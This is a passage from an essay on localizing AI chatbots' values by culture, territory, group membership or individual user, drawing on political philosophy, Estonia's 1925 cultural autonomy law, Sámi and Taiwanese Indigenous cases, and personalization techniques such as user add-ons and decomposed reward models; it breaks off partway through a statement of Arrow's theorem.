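Zhong and colleagues tested the proposed remedy by replacing the profile with a conversation. The share of users pulled towards the centre fell from 66% to 44% on average, and from 81% to 32% for GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1's fit to the actual person also fell, from 0.61 with a profile to between 0.54 and 0.57 with a conversation, below the 0.58 it achieved with no information at all. Its answers had moved away from the group without getting closer to the individual. This may be because another model wrote the conversations from the same profiles, and they were about careers and investments, which reveal little about a person's views on religion. A check with 80 real conversations measured distance from the group but not accuracy.

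The evidence therefore doesn't rule out using group information, because the harm depends on what a provider does with the guess. If a user from Kraków asks for help with her father's funeral, a chatbot can reasonably consider that the family may be Catholic. Unlike a survey researcher who has only a profile and must guess, the chatbot can ask her. It would be wrong to write a Catholic service without checking, and worse to keep suggesting one after she has said that her father was an atheist.

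### Do cultures have boundaries?

The figures on variance depend on two assumptions, that a culture is a set of shared values and that the people who share them can be separated from those who don't. Political philosophers have argued about both since the 1990s.

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka defends a version of the idea that cultures are distinct units. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), he argues that people can choose how to live only from the options their culture makes available and meaningful to them. What he calls societal cultures usually have a territory, a common language, and institutions that cover most of life, from schools to the economy. He bases his case for minority rights on people's need for such a culture.

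Waldron had already questioned this view in "Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative" (1992). He agrees that people need cultural materials but sees no reason why they should all come from one culture. He imagines someone of Irish ancestry in San Francisco who eats Chinese food and listens to Verdi on Japanese equipment. A chatbot localized to a single culture would fit this person poorly. Kymlicka answers that such people still live within one societal culture, that of English-speaking America, which has absorbed a great deal from elsewhere.

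Political theorist Seyla Benhabib traces the problem to treating cultures as wholes that correspond to groups of people. In *The Claims of Culture* (2002), she argues that a culture looks unified mainly from outside, to an observer who wants to understand or control it. Its members know it as a set of stories they argue over. For example, a grandmother and granddaughter who disagree about a headscarf may both appeal to the same tradition, and an outsider who records only the grandmother's version strengthens her side of the argument.

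In *Equal Recognition* (2014), Alan Patten accepts most of this criticism but tries to keep the idea of distinct cultures. He argues that people share a culture when they grew up under a common set of institutions and practices, at least partly separate from those that shaped other people, and pass these on to the next generation. A culture can therefore be distinct even if its members disagree about almost everything and it borrows heavily from its neighbours. It is less clear how separate the institutions must be, and someone who grew up between two cultures may belong to both or to neither.

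Patten's and Kymlicka's accounts of culture are both compatible with the finding that most variation in values lies within countries, because neither requires members of a culture to share values. Kymlicka uses the example of Quebec, where the Catholic Church lost much of its hold on public life in the 1960s but the culture continued. Surveys in 1955 and 1975 would have given very different results for what he considers the same culture.

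The best defences of bounded cultures support a chatbot that can describe the institutions people grew up with and the options they recognize, but even these defences give little support to tuning a chatbot to a survey average. In Benhabib's view, the chatbot should also be able to describe disputes within a culture. If a woman in Lucknow asked about arranged marriage, it could explain how families there usually go about it, who objects and why, and what other women have done.

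### Who may speak for a culture

Somebody still has to decide which institutions, stories and disputes go into the model. In *Digital Sovereignty Means Breaking the Western Monopoly on AI Meaning*, Mukherjee and Mathew (2026) argue that communities should decide this themselves. They write about semantic sovereignty, a community's right and ability to ensure that digital systems represent its language, culture, values and knowledge accurately and fairly. They object that a few Western developers currently decide what counts as a threat or a joke in languages such as Kannada and Amharic.

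They consider letting a community govern the training text, help design the system that rewards a model's answers during training, or supply rules for the model to consult as it answers. They favour having native speakers and cultural experts write a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticize and revise its own answers during training. Its main advantage is that people can read it and object to particular principles.

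The proposal draws on the principles of ownership, control, access and possession that First Nations in Canada developed for data about themselves. These principles work partly because many First Nations have governments or other recognized bodies that can hold the data and refuse requests. The tens of millions of people who speak Kannada have no equivalent body. The elected government of Karnataka, the Indian state where most of them live, also represents many people who speak other languages.

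Giving the job to experts doesn't remove the problem. Mukherjee and Mathew mention a model that fails to recognize a caste-coded term as harmful. Both the people who use such a term and the people it insults can be native speakers. If the experts come mainly from dominant castes, the community's constitution might treat the term as ordinary speech, with more authority than a company in California could claim. Adilazuarda and colleagues point out that research on AI and culture has tended to overlook caste because its categories come from Western debates about diversity. Local authors would be more likely to know about caste, but some would have an interest in how the model treats it.

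Latam-GPT is an example of a regional effort. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates the project with universities, libraries and other institutions across Latin America, and launched the model in February 2026. The partners contributed Spanish and Portuguese text so that the model would cover more of the region's history and daily life than foreign models do. The first version builds on Meta's Llama, so it probably keeps some of Llama's values.

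The project has a good claim to supply knowledge, but a weaker claim to supply values. Libraries in Lima and archives in São Paulo hold material that an American company might never collect, and a historian can correct a mistake about the War of the Pacific without anyone holding a vote. For values, in Miller's terms, the project's domain is Latin America, but its constituency is whoever took part in building the model. No Latin American electorate chose them, and building the model in Santiago doesn't settle the disagreement between Argentines and Salvadorans about abortion. A corpus built from contributions also gives more influence to countries with well-funded libraries.

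Because Latam-GPT is an open model, a group that dislikes it can make its own version. For example, an organization of Mapuche, the largest Indigenous people in Chile, could in principle retrain it on text they select. Retraining takes money and skill that many groups don't have, and it does more to help a group leave the project than to influence it.

Mukherjee and Mathew recognize that an authoritarian government could use the language of cultural self-determination to enforce conformity. They reply that a Western monoculture causes resentment, which authoritarians exploit. This is a fair criticism of a monoculture, but it gives a provider no way to tell a community from a ministry that claims to speak for it. If Abu Dhabi sent OpenAI a constitution for Emirati culture, OpenAI would need a way to decide whether to accept it.

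Benhabib would let cultural groups run some of their own affairs if members have the same rights as everyone else, if nobody is assigned to a group merely by birth, and if members are free to leave. Under the second condition, a chatbot could not infer a user's culture from her name or her parents' country and then adapt its values without telling her. The user could choose a Moroccan or a Mapuche setting, read the principles behind it and switch it off. Under the first condition, choosing a setting could not take away any protection that other users have, so a woman who had chosen one would still get a full answer about how to leave a violent husband.

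## Minorities and diasporas: values by territory or by membership

Benhabib wants people to choose their own cultural group. About a century ago, a few politicians in Central Europe tried to write a similar idea into law. Citizens would declare their nationality on an official register and elect a council to run that nationality's schools. A company that localizes an AI by country faces the same problem those politicians did, because many people live among a majority whose values they don't share.

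There are two basic ways to decide whose norms apply to someone. Under the territorial principle, everyone in a place comes under the same norms, as with speed limits. Under the personality principle, norms follow a person's group membership wherever they live. Lebanon still uses the personality principle for marriage, so a Maronite couple and a Sunni couple in the same apartment block in Beirut are subject to different divorce laws.

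### Renner's and Bauer's national registers

The best-known advocates of the personality principle were Karl Renner and Otto Bauer, two Social Democrats in the Habsburg Empire. They thought of a nation as a community of persons, and *Accommodating National Diversity within States* explains that a common language, a shared fate and a sense of belonging mattered more to this community than land did. In much of the empire, no border could have separated the nationalities. Czech and German speakers lived in the same towns in Bohemia and Moravia, and each side wanted the local schools and courts to use its language. Renner compared these disputes to Europe's religious conflicts, which eased once Catholics and Protestants could live on the same street and belong to different churches.

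Under Renner's plan, each adult citizen would declare a nationality and join its register. The people on the register would elect a council, which could tax them and run their schools and cultural institutions anywhere in the state. A common parliament would keep control of the army, the economy and most of the law. A Czech who moved from Prague to Vienna would still belong to the Czech nation and could send her children to its schools. Moravia adopted a small part of this in 1905, when it divided most voters for its provincial assembly into Czech and German rolls. The empire collapsed in 1918 before anyone had tried the rest.

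An AI provider that followed Renner would choose which values to apply to a user by the register on which that person had enrolled. Unlike Spanish speakers and the members of most cultures, the people on a register would have a body that could choose values on their behalf and later revise them. But that body's scope would be narrow, because Renner's councils had no say over wages, land or war.

### Twelve million people in four states

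Suppose a people of 12 million lives in four neighbouring states, each with a population of 20 million. They number 3 million in each state, or 15% of its population. A provider gives each state a default that follows the majority view there.

A majority in one state of 20 million is just over 10 million. Even if all 3 million members of the people agree on a question, they need more than 7 million of the other 17 million residents, or about 41%, to agree with them. On questions where they really differ from their neighbours, they lose in all four states and so don't set the values in any of them, although they outnumber the population of Sweden.

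Using averages instead of majorities helps only a little. If the minority averages 8 on a ten-point scale and everyone else averages 3, the national average is 0.15 × 8 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.75. Combining the four states doesn't help, since the minority would still be 15% of the population (12 million out of 80 million).

The states could also create a self-governing region. Suppose 8 million of the people live in adjoining border districts with 2 million others, and each state contributes a quarter of the region.

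| Arrangement | Size of each unit | The people's share of it |
|---|---|---|
| A default for each state | 20 million | 15% |
| One default for all four states | 80 million | 15% |
| A border region with its own default | 10 million | 80% |
| What remains of each state outside the region | 17.5 million | 5.7% |
| A membership register | Up to 12 million | 100% |

The region helps the 8 million who live in it, but the 4 million outside have even less influence than before, and 2 million other people become a minority. A membership register avoids both problems, but its members will still disagree. If the 12 million split 60 to 40 over assisted dying, 4.8 million of them will lose the vote.

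The example is deliberately unfavourable to setting values by territory. The 17 million others in each state will often disagree among themselves, and the minority's votes may then decide the result. The loss also matters less where users can easily change the default.

### Estonia's law of 1925

Estonia came closest to carrying out Renner's plan. Smith (2016), in *Estonia*, describes a law of February 1925 that let Germans, Russians, Swedes and any other minority of more than 3,000 people establish their own cultural self-government. A group's representatives first applied to the national government. If it approved, they drew up a list of all citizens the state had recorded as having the group's nationality. The list then went on public display for two months, during which people could add or remove their names.

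The group could hold an election if at least half of its members, by the census count, were on the register, and the election was valid if at least half of those registered voted. In the example, these fairly low thresholds would be met if 6 million people enrolled and 3 million voted, so a little over 1.5 million could decide for the 6 million on the register. Estonia's Germans did much better than the minimum. The census had counted 11,989 Germans of voting age, 11,562 people enrolled, and 67% of those voted. Smith takes the high enrolment partly as a sign that the line between Germans and Estonians was still fluid.

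The elected councils ran schools, hired teachers, drew up curricula and taxed the people on the register. The Ministry of Education had to ratify their decisions about schools, and the Interior Ministry had to approve their taxes. According to the Estonian Jewish Museum's *The Declaration of the Cultural Autonomy of the Jewish National Minority*, the greatest fear in parliament was that cultural autonomy could create a state within a state. German leaders won over a leading opponent by agreeing to limit the councils to schooling and culture, and parliament also removed welfare and church affairs from the bill.

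The law worked best for scattered groups. Germans weren't a majority in any municipality, and most of their children had attended private schools that were short of money. The German council combined those schools with the public ones in a single network and made elementary education free. Jews were an even smaller group. The share of Jewish pupils who attended schools run by the Jewish council rose from 33% in the mid-1920s to 56% by 1935.

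Russians, by far the largest minority, never used the law. Most lived in compact rural areas near Lake Peipus and the eastern border, where ordinary law already provided state-funded Russian schools. They could also use Russian in local government in municipalities where they were the majority. Smith adds that they were mostly poor and their leaders were divided. So the personality principle suited the Germans and Jews, while most Russians got enough of what they wanted under the territorial principle.

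A register also requires someone to decide which groups exist. Tark (2026), in *Depriving Small Ethnic Minorities of Legal Existence?*, examines cases from the 1920s in which people wanted their identity documents to list them as German. The Supreme Court let them choose, but reasoned that this freedom covered only groups that met the conditions of the 1925 law. Smaller minorities therefore had no legal existence. Tark finds that the rulings made little practical difference to individuals. A menu of cultures in a chatbot could be stricter, because a user can't select a group the provider has left out.

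Estonia's arrangement declined along with its democracy. In the late 1920s a law stopped people of Estonian descent from choosing German nationality. Konstantin Päts, who had supported cultural autonomy as prime minister, suspended parliamentary democracy in 1934. A law from that year required any child with at least one Estonian parent to attend an Estonian-language school, whatever the family wanted. Most Germans left for the Reich at the end of 1939, and the Jewish institutions survived until late 1940, after the Soviet Union annexed the country.

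### ChatGPT in Estonian schools

OpenAI is piloting a student version of ChatGPT in Estonia as part of a national programme called AI Leap. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study for public servants, OpenAI built the app with researchers at the University of Tartu. If a student asks for an essay on Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for the app's behaviour, such as prompting students to catch their own mistakes. The pilot year covered all 154 upper secondary schools, and about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 could use the app from late January 2026. The app replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons.

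There are good reasons for this rule. Estonian has only about a million speakers, and President Alar Karis told Euronews (2025) he feared that young people would otherwise switch to English. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that AI Leap works with the Estonian Language Institute to improve the models' linguistic and cultural accuracy. Van Parijs's argument about language and territory supports this kind of localization.

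However, many people in Estonia grow up speaking a language other than Estonian. On January 1, 2026, 276,125 of the country's 1,360,745 residents, or about one in five, were ethnic Russians, according to official figures in Global Estonian's *Eestis elab 224 erinevast rahvusest inimesi*. Statistics Estonia's *There are people of 224 different ethnic nationalities living in Estonia* also counts 75,250 Ukrainians, some of whom speak Russian at home. In the 2021 census, more than a quarter of residents gave Russian as their mother tongue. In Ida-Viru county, on the Russian border, only about a fifth of the population is Estonian.

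Suppose a sixteen-year-old in Narva, who speaks Russian with her family, asks the app to explain photosynthesis. An answer in Estonian gives her practice in a language she needs, especially as the country is moving all its schools to Estonian by 2030, but it also makes a difficult subject harder. The Baltic Times' *Study* (2026) describes research by Birute Klaas-Lang, a professor at the University of Tartu, on how parents, most of them Russian-speaking, see the change. In Tartu they clearly regarded Estonian as necessary. Motivation was much weaker in Ida-Viru county and the Lasnamäe district of Tallinn, where people hear less Estonian in daily life. Parents' main worries included the quality of education and the growing workload.

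AI Leap commissioned a risk assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which identified 12 risks. One is that the app may have too little grounding in Estonian culture, and another is that a foreign provider's app may convey values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. Both treat Estonia as a single unit that needs protection from a foreign company. None of the 12, as AI Leap summarizes them, concerns students from Russian-speaking homes, whose families may disagree with the state as well as with OpenAI.

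They are most likely to disagree about history. The same student might ask about the Bronze Soldier, a Soviet war memorial that the government moved out of central Tallinn in 2007, setting off riots. Many Estonians saw the statue as a symbol of occupation, while many Russian speakers associated it with relatives who had died fighting Nazi Germany. She isn't entitled to an app that denies the Soviet annexation of Estonia, but the app can tell her the truth about it and still explain why her grandmother used to leave flowers at the statue.

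A Russian-language version would make the app easier for her to understand, but Russian speakers would have no more control over it. An elected council could speak for them, and Estonia's newer law on cultural autonomy allows minorities to elect one. The text in Riigi Teataja, the official gazette, requires a minority to apply through its national cultural association or a union of such associations. The version on Refworld allows an election only if at least half the people on the register agree to be on the voters' list. Ingrian Finns and Swedes have elected councils under this law, but Russians have not.

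The newer law also defines a national minority as a group of Estonian citizens. Statistics Estonia's *1,360,745 people* reports that 5.5% of residents have Russian citizenship and 4.3% have undetermined citizenship. These people, about 133,000 in total and most of them Russian speakers, could not take part, even though their children and grandchildren may use the app. Because neither group can vote in national elections, the state that localizes the app doesn't represent them, and the available minority council wouldn't either.

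It is too early to say how well the app works. By March 2026, 7,700 students had activated it, and slightly under half of them used it each week. The University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI are running a randomized trial on learning, with results due later in 2026. There appears to be no published evaluation of the app for Russian-speaking students. Comparing the trial's results by home language would at least show whether the Estonian-only rule slows some students down.

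### The Sámi and the Kurds

Perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 Sámi live in Norway, Sweden, Finland and north-western Russia, and they are a tiny minority of each country's population. Norway, Sweden and Finland each have a Sámi parliament, and people enrol themselves to vote for it. In Norway, applicants must consider themselves Sámi and must also have spoken Sámi at home, have a parent, grandparent or great-grandparent who did, or be the child of someone on the roll. A Sámi who has moved to Oslo can vote just as one in Karasjok can.

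These parliaments are probably the best existing examples of bodies that could decide on values for a people by membership. Norway's already sets the curriculum for teaching the Sámi languages. OpenAI could ask an elected assembly how a Sámi setting should treat reindeer herding, or which traditional songs it shouldn't reproduce. A council links the three parliaments, but Russia doesn't recognize a Sámi parliament on its side of the border, so even the Sámi have no elected body that can decide for all of them.

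The Sámi have had to argue over who counts as Sámi. After Finland's Sámi Parliament refused to add some people to its electoral roll, the country's Supreme Administrative Court ordered it to include them. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee found that the order had violated the rights of the Sámi, partly because it weakened their say over their own membership. An AI company that decided for itself who qualified for a Sámi setting might cause a similar dispute.

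The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, supports the Sámi position. Article 3 explicitly gives Indigenous peoples the right of self-determination, which includes autonomy in their internal and local affairs (Article 4). They may determine their own membership (Article 33), and those divided by borders may maintain cultural and political ties across them (Article 36). Article 31 covers control over their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, which an AI company would need to build a Sámi model. The Declaration isn't a treaty, and no court enforces it. Article 46 rules out using it to break up a state.

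Many Indigenous communities already apply these ideas to data. Scassa (2023), in *Sovereignty and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that they call control over data sovereignty because they see it as part of self-determination. Scassa draws on the political scientist Peter Russell, who treats sovereignty as a claim that needs both legitimacy and effectiveness. A community could have a legitimate claim to govern how a model represents it but lack the engineers or computers to make that claim effective.

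There are perhaps 30 to 40 million Kurds, and most live as minorities in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria. Where they have their own institutions, these are territorial. The Kurdistan Region of Iraq has its own parliament and government, which could plausibly commission a Kurdish chatbot for local schools. But its authority doesn't extend to Kurds in Baghdad or in Diyarbakır, Turkey, and it also governs the Assyrians and Turkmens who live in the region. Turkey's constitution forbids schools to teach any language except Turkish as a mother tongue, so a Kurdish school council isn't possible there for now.

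A provider could offer one Kurdish setting across all four countries, but no institution could tell the provider what to include. Kurdish parties disagree about religion, socialism and whether to seek a state, and some have fought each other. The two main written forms of Kurdish use different alphabets. The Declaration helps the Kurds less than the Sámi, because it doesn't define "Indigenous" and most Kurdish parties describe the Kurds as a nation. A membership register would therefore need a trusted body to run it before it could serve Kurds in all four countries.

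### Sixteen nations and their models

The most specific proposal for localizing AI by membership comes from Taiwan, where the government recognizes 16 Indigenous peoples who make up 2 to 3% of the population. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, describes them as "all sovereign in some sense" and wants each to fine-tune its own small model, so that no national or corporate headquarters decides for them. A community could choose to adopt a capability that another had developed. Tang says the Indigenous community itself should control this process, rather than a national commission.

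Tang calls the wider idea "nested stewardship". Hakka speakers, Hoklo speakers and individual cities would also tune models for their own cultures. According to Tang, public assemblies in Taipei and Tainan in 2023 produced different principles for how models should behave. An Amis resident of Taipei would therefore belong to at least two of these units, which the proposal allows.

The proposal has practical advantages. A small model costs little to adapt and can run on a community's own computers. The state already records Indigenous status in its household registers, and some of the language material exists. FormosanBank, a collection of data and software for Taiwan's Indigenous languages, includes tools that transcribe spoken Amis and Paiwan. But while more than 200,000 people are Amis, only a few hundred are Kanakanavu, and very few of those speak the language fluently. A model tuned on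 the little text they have would probably keep most of the base model's values. The 16 peoples also have 42 language varieties, so some would need to cover several varieties with one model or build several models.

It is also unclear who would decide for each people. Indigenous voters fill six reserved seats in Taiwan's legislature, but they don't elect a separate member for each people. Taiwan Insight's *Who Represents Indigenous Peoples in Taiwan's Language Policy?* (2026) argues that the most important representative in making the Indigenous languages law was the Council of Indigenous Peoples, which is part of the central government. The Council has experience of this work, but it is close to the kind of national commission that Tang wants to avoid. Each people would need its own recognized body, and some peoples are better organized than others.

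The number 16 is the result of government decisions. In 2022 Taiwan's Constitutional Court ruled that the law on Indigenous status had wrongly left out peoples such as the Siraya, who had campaigned for recognition for years. Under a strict version of Tang's proposal, the Siraya would have had no model of their own until the state recognized them. Lack of official recognition is less of an obstacle now than it was in Estonia in the 1920s, because a group can tune an open model without it.

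### When members live abroad

Membership is harder to judge when people have left their homeland. In "Stakeholder Citizenship and Transnational Political Participation" (2007), the political theorist Rainer Bauböck proposes that people have a claim to membership in a political community if the circumstances of their lives tie their own autonomy or well-being to its common good. He looks for objective ties, such as having lived under a state's authority for a large part of one's life or depending on it for long-term protection, and doesn't consider ancestry or affection enough by themselves.

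A woman who moved from Izmir to Cologne at thirty, and whose parents and pension are still in Turkey, has a stake in how Turkey governs itself. After some years she has a stake in Germany too, and Bauböck sees nothing wrong with belonging to both. Her granddaughter, who was born in Cologne and visits Izmir for two weeks each summer, probably has a stake only in Germany.

Bauböck designed the test for citizenship and voting, so it applies to only part of the question about AI. The granddaughter may want a chatbot that understands how her family celebrates Ramadan even if she has no claim to help choose Turkey's laws. She can use a Turkish setting without having a right to vote on what it contains. If a provider treated everyone who used the setting as entitled to vote, the diaspora would have too much influence over Turkey. Limiting the setting to people with a vote would exclude her for no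 good reason.

Applying the personality principle carelessly could also let a homeland government influence what emigrants' assistants tell them. Suppose a company gave every Turkish citizen a version that the Turkish government had approved. The woman in Cologne would then get that government's preferred answers about Turkish politics, even though it has no jurisdiction in Germany. This would be worse for a refugee who had fled her government. State media already reach speakers abroad through the training text, but an official version would let a ministry change what emigrants read at any time, and perhaps learn what they had asked.

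Governments have long tried to keep this kind of influence over emigrants. For decades, Turkey's religious authority has sent imams to mosques in Germany and paid their salaries, and in late 2023 the two countries agreed to phase out the practice. Interwar Germany similarly gave large annual subsidies to the institutions of Estonia's German minority, and after Hitler came to power many Estonians saw them as a channel for Nazi influence. Smith notes that leading members of the German council disliked Nazism. The Estonian government still temporarily suspended the council's work when a Nazi sympathizer briefly took over the main Baltic German party. Homeland influence can therefore harm a minority even if its representatives resist it, because neighbours may stop trusting the minority.

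The danger is much smaller if the people who use a diaspora version also control it. Kurds in Germany could elect a council from among themselves to oversee a Kurdish setting that neither the Turkish government nor the Kurdish government in Erbil could change. The company should also never assign such a setting by passport, since an emigrant who wants her homeland's official view can easily look it up.

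### Objections to registers

The most serious objection to membership registers is that a later government may use them to find people. When Germany occupied the Netherlands in 1940, it took over an unusually complete system of population records, and in 1941 it made Jews register separately. These records helped the occupiers deport them, and about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust. In 1962 Syria used a one-day census in Hasakah province to strip roughly 120,000 Kurds of their citizenship.

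An AI provider could reduce this risk by restricting who can vote on a setting but not who can use it. Only people on the Sámi electoral roll could vote on what a Sámi setting contains, but anyone could use it, including a Norwegian teacher preparing a lesson. The company would then not need to know which users are Sámi. A user's choice might still be visible in her account, and the police in an authoritarian state could treat everyone who had chosen a Uyghur setting as Uyghur. Storing the choice only on her device would help, but in some countries it would be safer not to offer such a setting at all.

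A second objection concerns minorities within minorities. Giving power to a group often means giving it to the group's leaders, who may use it against women, dissenters or the young. Kymlicka responds by distinguishing external protections, which shield a group from decisions by the larger society, from internal restrictions, which a group uses to control its own members. He accepts external protections, within limits, and generally rejects internal restrictions. By this standard, the group's council could stop an AI company from reproducing sacred stories, but it couldn't have the company's chatbot withhold information about contraception from the group's women.

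Some rules are both external protections and internal restrictions. Julia Martinez belonged to Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American people in New Mexico, and had married a Navajo man. Their children grew up on the Pueblo but could not become members, whereas the children of men who married outsiders could. The Pueblo presented the rule as a way to preserve its community, which makes it an external protection, but it also treated women worse than men. In 1978 the US Supreme Court left the matter to the Pueblo. Kymlicka is wary of outsiders imposing liberal rules on a self-governing people, so we can use his distinction to explain what was wrong with the rule, but not to decide who should have changed it.

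Chandran Kukathas, a political theorist who doubts that groups have rights at all, argues in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) that people may associate on whatever terms they accept, including illiberal ones, as long as they are free to leave. Estonia's Jewish council provides an example of such exit. Its Zionist majority voted to make Hebrew a language of instruction at the Jewish secondary school in Tallinn. Some parents objected and supported a private Yiddish school instead, which the council refused to include in its network. When the council later gained the exclusive right to decide whether members could move their children to schools outside the network, a number of parents left the register.

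Leaving was fairly easy for these parents because they gave up only a legal status. They were still Jewish and didn't have to move or break with their families. Susan Moller Okin, a feminist philosopher, objected that the people with the most reason to leave a group are often the least able to. A girl who marries at sixteen, with little schooling and no money of her own, may not know that she has a choice. She could find out from a chatbot. If the group's leaders control its answers about divorce or shelters, they also control her ability to leave, and exit no longer limits their power. A provider that relies on exit therefore has to keep information about leaving outside any council's control.

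In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar proposes a way to avoid forcing women to choose between their rights and their community. The group and the state would share authority by dividing each area of law into separate matters. In family law, for example, the group might decide who counts as married and the state might decide who gets the house, so neither controls the whole of a woman's divorce. A woman can also turn from one authority to the other at agreed points if the first fails her. Shachar hopes the risk of losing members' loyalty in this way will give leaders a reason to treat them better.

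This suits a chatbot quite well, because one answer can draw on several authorities. If an Orthodox Jewish woman in London asks about divorce, a rabbinical body could explain what a religious divorce requires, while English law would determine what the chatbot tells her about property, custody and protection from violence. The rabbinical body could not remove the legal information. In practice, the two subjects are harder to separate. Under Orthodox law a husband normally has to consent to the divorce, and some husbands refuse unless their wives give up money or property. A chatbot that kept the two subjects entirely apart might never warn her about this pressure.

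A third objection is that people belong to several groups. Under Renner's plan, each citizen was to choose one nationality, which was difficult for someone with a Czech father and a German mother. Estonia eventually made the choice for mixed families by sending their children to Estonian schools. Software can let a user select two settings or none. But two groups may claim authority over the same matter, and Shachar's method, which divides matters between a group and a state, is less useful when both claimants are groups.

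The Kurdish woman in Berlin would face this difficulty if she asked whether to move back to look after her father. German law determines what happens to her residence permit if she leaves, and Turkish law determines what care he can get. Her relatives may expect a daughter to come home, while her Kurdish friends in Berlin may think her brother should go instead. A chatbot can describe all of this accurately, but no register can settle how much weight she should give each part.

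## Localizing to the individual user

Localizing to the individual user, or personalization, treats each person as a separate unit. A chatbot could leave that weighing to the woman in Berlin and give her an answer that suits her without first classifying her as German, Turkish or Kurdish. Altman fell back on this approach when Carlson asked him about opponents of gay marriage.

### Ways to fit a model to one person

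The simplest method is a written instruction. The user describes how she wants the chatbot to behave, and the provider adds her text to the start of every conversation. It works like a developer's hidden instruction, except that the user writes it and can change it.

A chatbot with memory summarizes past conversations and adds the summary to the next one. A user who asked about prayer times in March may get answers in June that take her faith into account.

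A provider can also measure a user's values with a questionnaire. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* uses one in which people read 57 short descriptions of a person and rate how similar each is to themselves. The ratings give scores on 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work, such as tradition and achievement. Scores are relative to the person's own average, so a value that matters less than average to them gets a negative score. When the user asks the model a question, the system rates each value's relevance to it as 0, 0.5 or 1, multiplies this by the user's score, and puts the two values with the highest products in the prompt. For example, a user who scores 1.5 on tradition and 2 on achievement might ask about looking after her father. If the system rates tradition's relevance as 1 and achievement's as 0.5, the products are 1.5 and 1,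 so tradition ranks above achievement.

These methods change only the text that the model reads. Developers can also change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Retraining a whole model for every user would cost too much, so they usually freeze the model and train a small add-on. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) makes the personal part even smaller by building each user's add-on from one matrix shared by all users and another specific to that user. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one model for everybody and gave each user ten "soft tokens", learned strings of numbers placed before the prompt, where words would normally go.

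The last method works on the reward, a score that predicts how much people will like an answer. Developers use it to train a model, or to pick the best of several answers the model has drafted. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) splits it into a shared part and a personal part:

rᵤ(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δᵤ)

Here x is the prompt, y is a possible answer, and rᵤ(x, y) is the score the system predicts user u would give that answer. The term e(x, y) is a long list of numbers describing the prompt and answer together. V is a matrix, the same for all users, that condenses this list into scores on a few dimensions along which people's preferences differ. The weights w̄ measure how much the population as a whole cares about each dimension, and δᵤ is how far user u departs from that. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication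 yields a single number. Setting δᵤ to zero for everyone leaves an ordinary averaged model.

Suppose there are two dimensions, family duty and independence. Real dimensions are learned in training and need not have names. One answer scores 3 on duty and 1 on independence, and another scores 1 and 3. If the population weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the first answer gets 1.8 and the second 2.2, so an averaged model ranks the second higher. A user whose deviation is +0.3 on duty and −0.3 on independence has weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The first answer gets 2.4 with her weights, and the second gets 1.6.

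A new user has no deviation yet. *LoRe* (2025), which uses a similar design, keeps the shared part fixed and estimates only the new user's weights from a handful of her judgements. A handful is enough because there are few weights to learn, but with the shared part fixed, the system can represent her only along dimensions on which earlier users differed.

### Stated and inferred values

A user can state her values, by writing them down or answering questions about them, or the system can infer them from other things she does. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, draw a similar distinction between explicit signals, such as written preferences and ratings, and implicit ones, such as conversational cues. They note that users consciously reflect when giving explicit signals but are passive when the signals are implicit.

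Ratings fall in between. A user who gives an answer five stars has chosen to give feedback, but she hasn't said why she liked it. If the answer was short and also mentioned God, the system has to infer which she liked.

A system that infers a user's values can get them wrong without the user knowing. If a teacher asks about Catholic funerals while preparing a lesson, the system may treat the teacher as devout from then on. Users can avoid this by stating their values, but that takes work, and Kirk and colleagues point out that minorities may have to do the most, because the system's defaults fit them worst.

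People seem to prefer personalization methods that ask for their input. *PRISM-X* participants rated six methods on usefulness, comfort and control. Methods based on explicit input averaged 74 out of 100, and the others averaged 53. Written instructions scored highest, at about 76, and a camera that tracks facial expressions scored lowest, at about 36. Using the full chat history scored about 64, with higher ratings for usefulness than for comfort.

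### The case for a unit of one

Gârbacea (2026) makes the fullest recent case for localizing to the individual user in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. Training usually pools the judgements of a few thousand people into one reward, and Gârbacea argues that this reward serves an "average user" who may not exist. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example. One user prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another prefers the reverse, so the pooled reward scores the two answers about equally and satisfies neither user.

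This happens only when opinion is fairly evenly split. In Gârbacea's own example, 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats. A model trained on their pooled judgements becomes direct, which suits the 60% well. The objection then is that the same people may be in the 40% every time.

One advantage of personalization is that a chatbot can take a minority view into account even if that view would lose a vote. The people of 12 million spread over four states could never set the default in any of them, but each member could have her own settings. The same is true of the 4.8 million who would have lost the vote on assisted dying within their own register. Officials also would not have to decide which groups exist. The Siraya would not have to wait for Taiwan's government to recognize them, and a child with an Estonian mother and a German father would not have to be assigned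 to either group.

Cost used to be a strong objection to localizing to individual users, but Gârbacea mentions a system that serves thousands of personal add-ons from a single graphics processor. Another objection is that current models already satisfy most people. Gârbacea replies that users can't miss a better fit they have never experienced, and that high average satisfaction can hide a minority the model consistently serves badly.

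### The appeal to Arrow's theorem

Gârbacea also invokes a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Suppose a group has to combine its members' rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Arrow showed that no method can always meet four conditions:

- The result is consistent, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.
- If everybody prefers A to B, then A beats B.
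- Whether A beats B depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person dictates the result.

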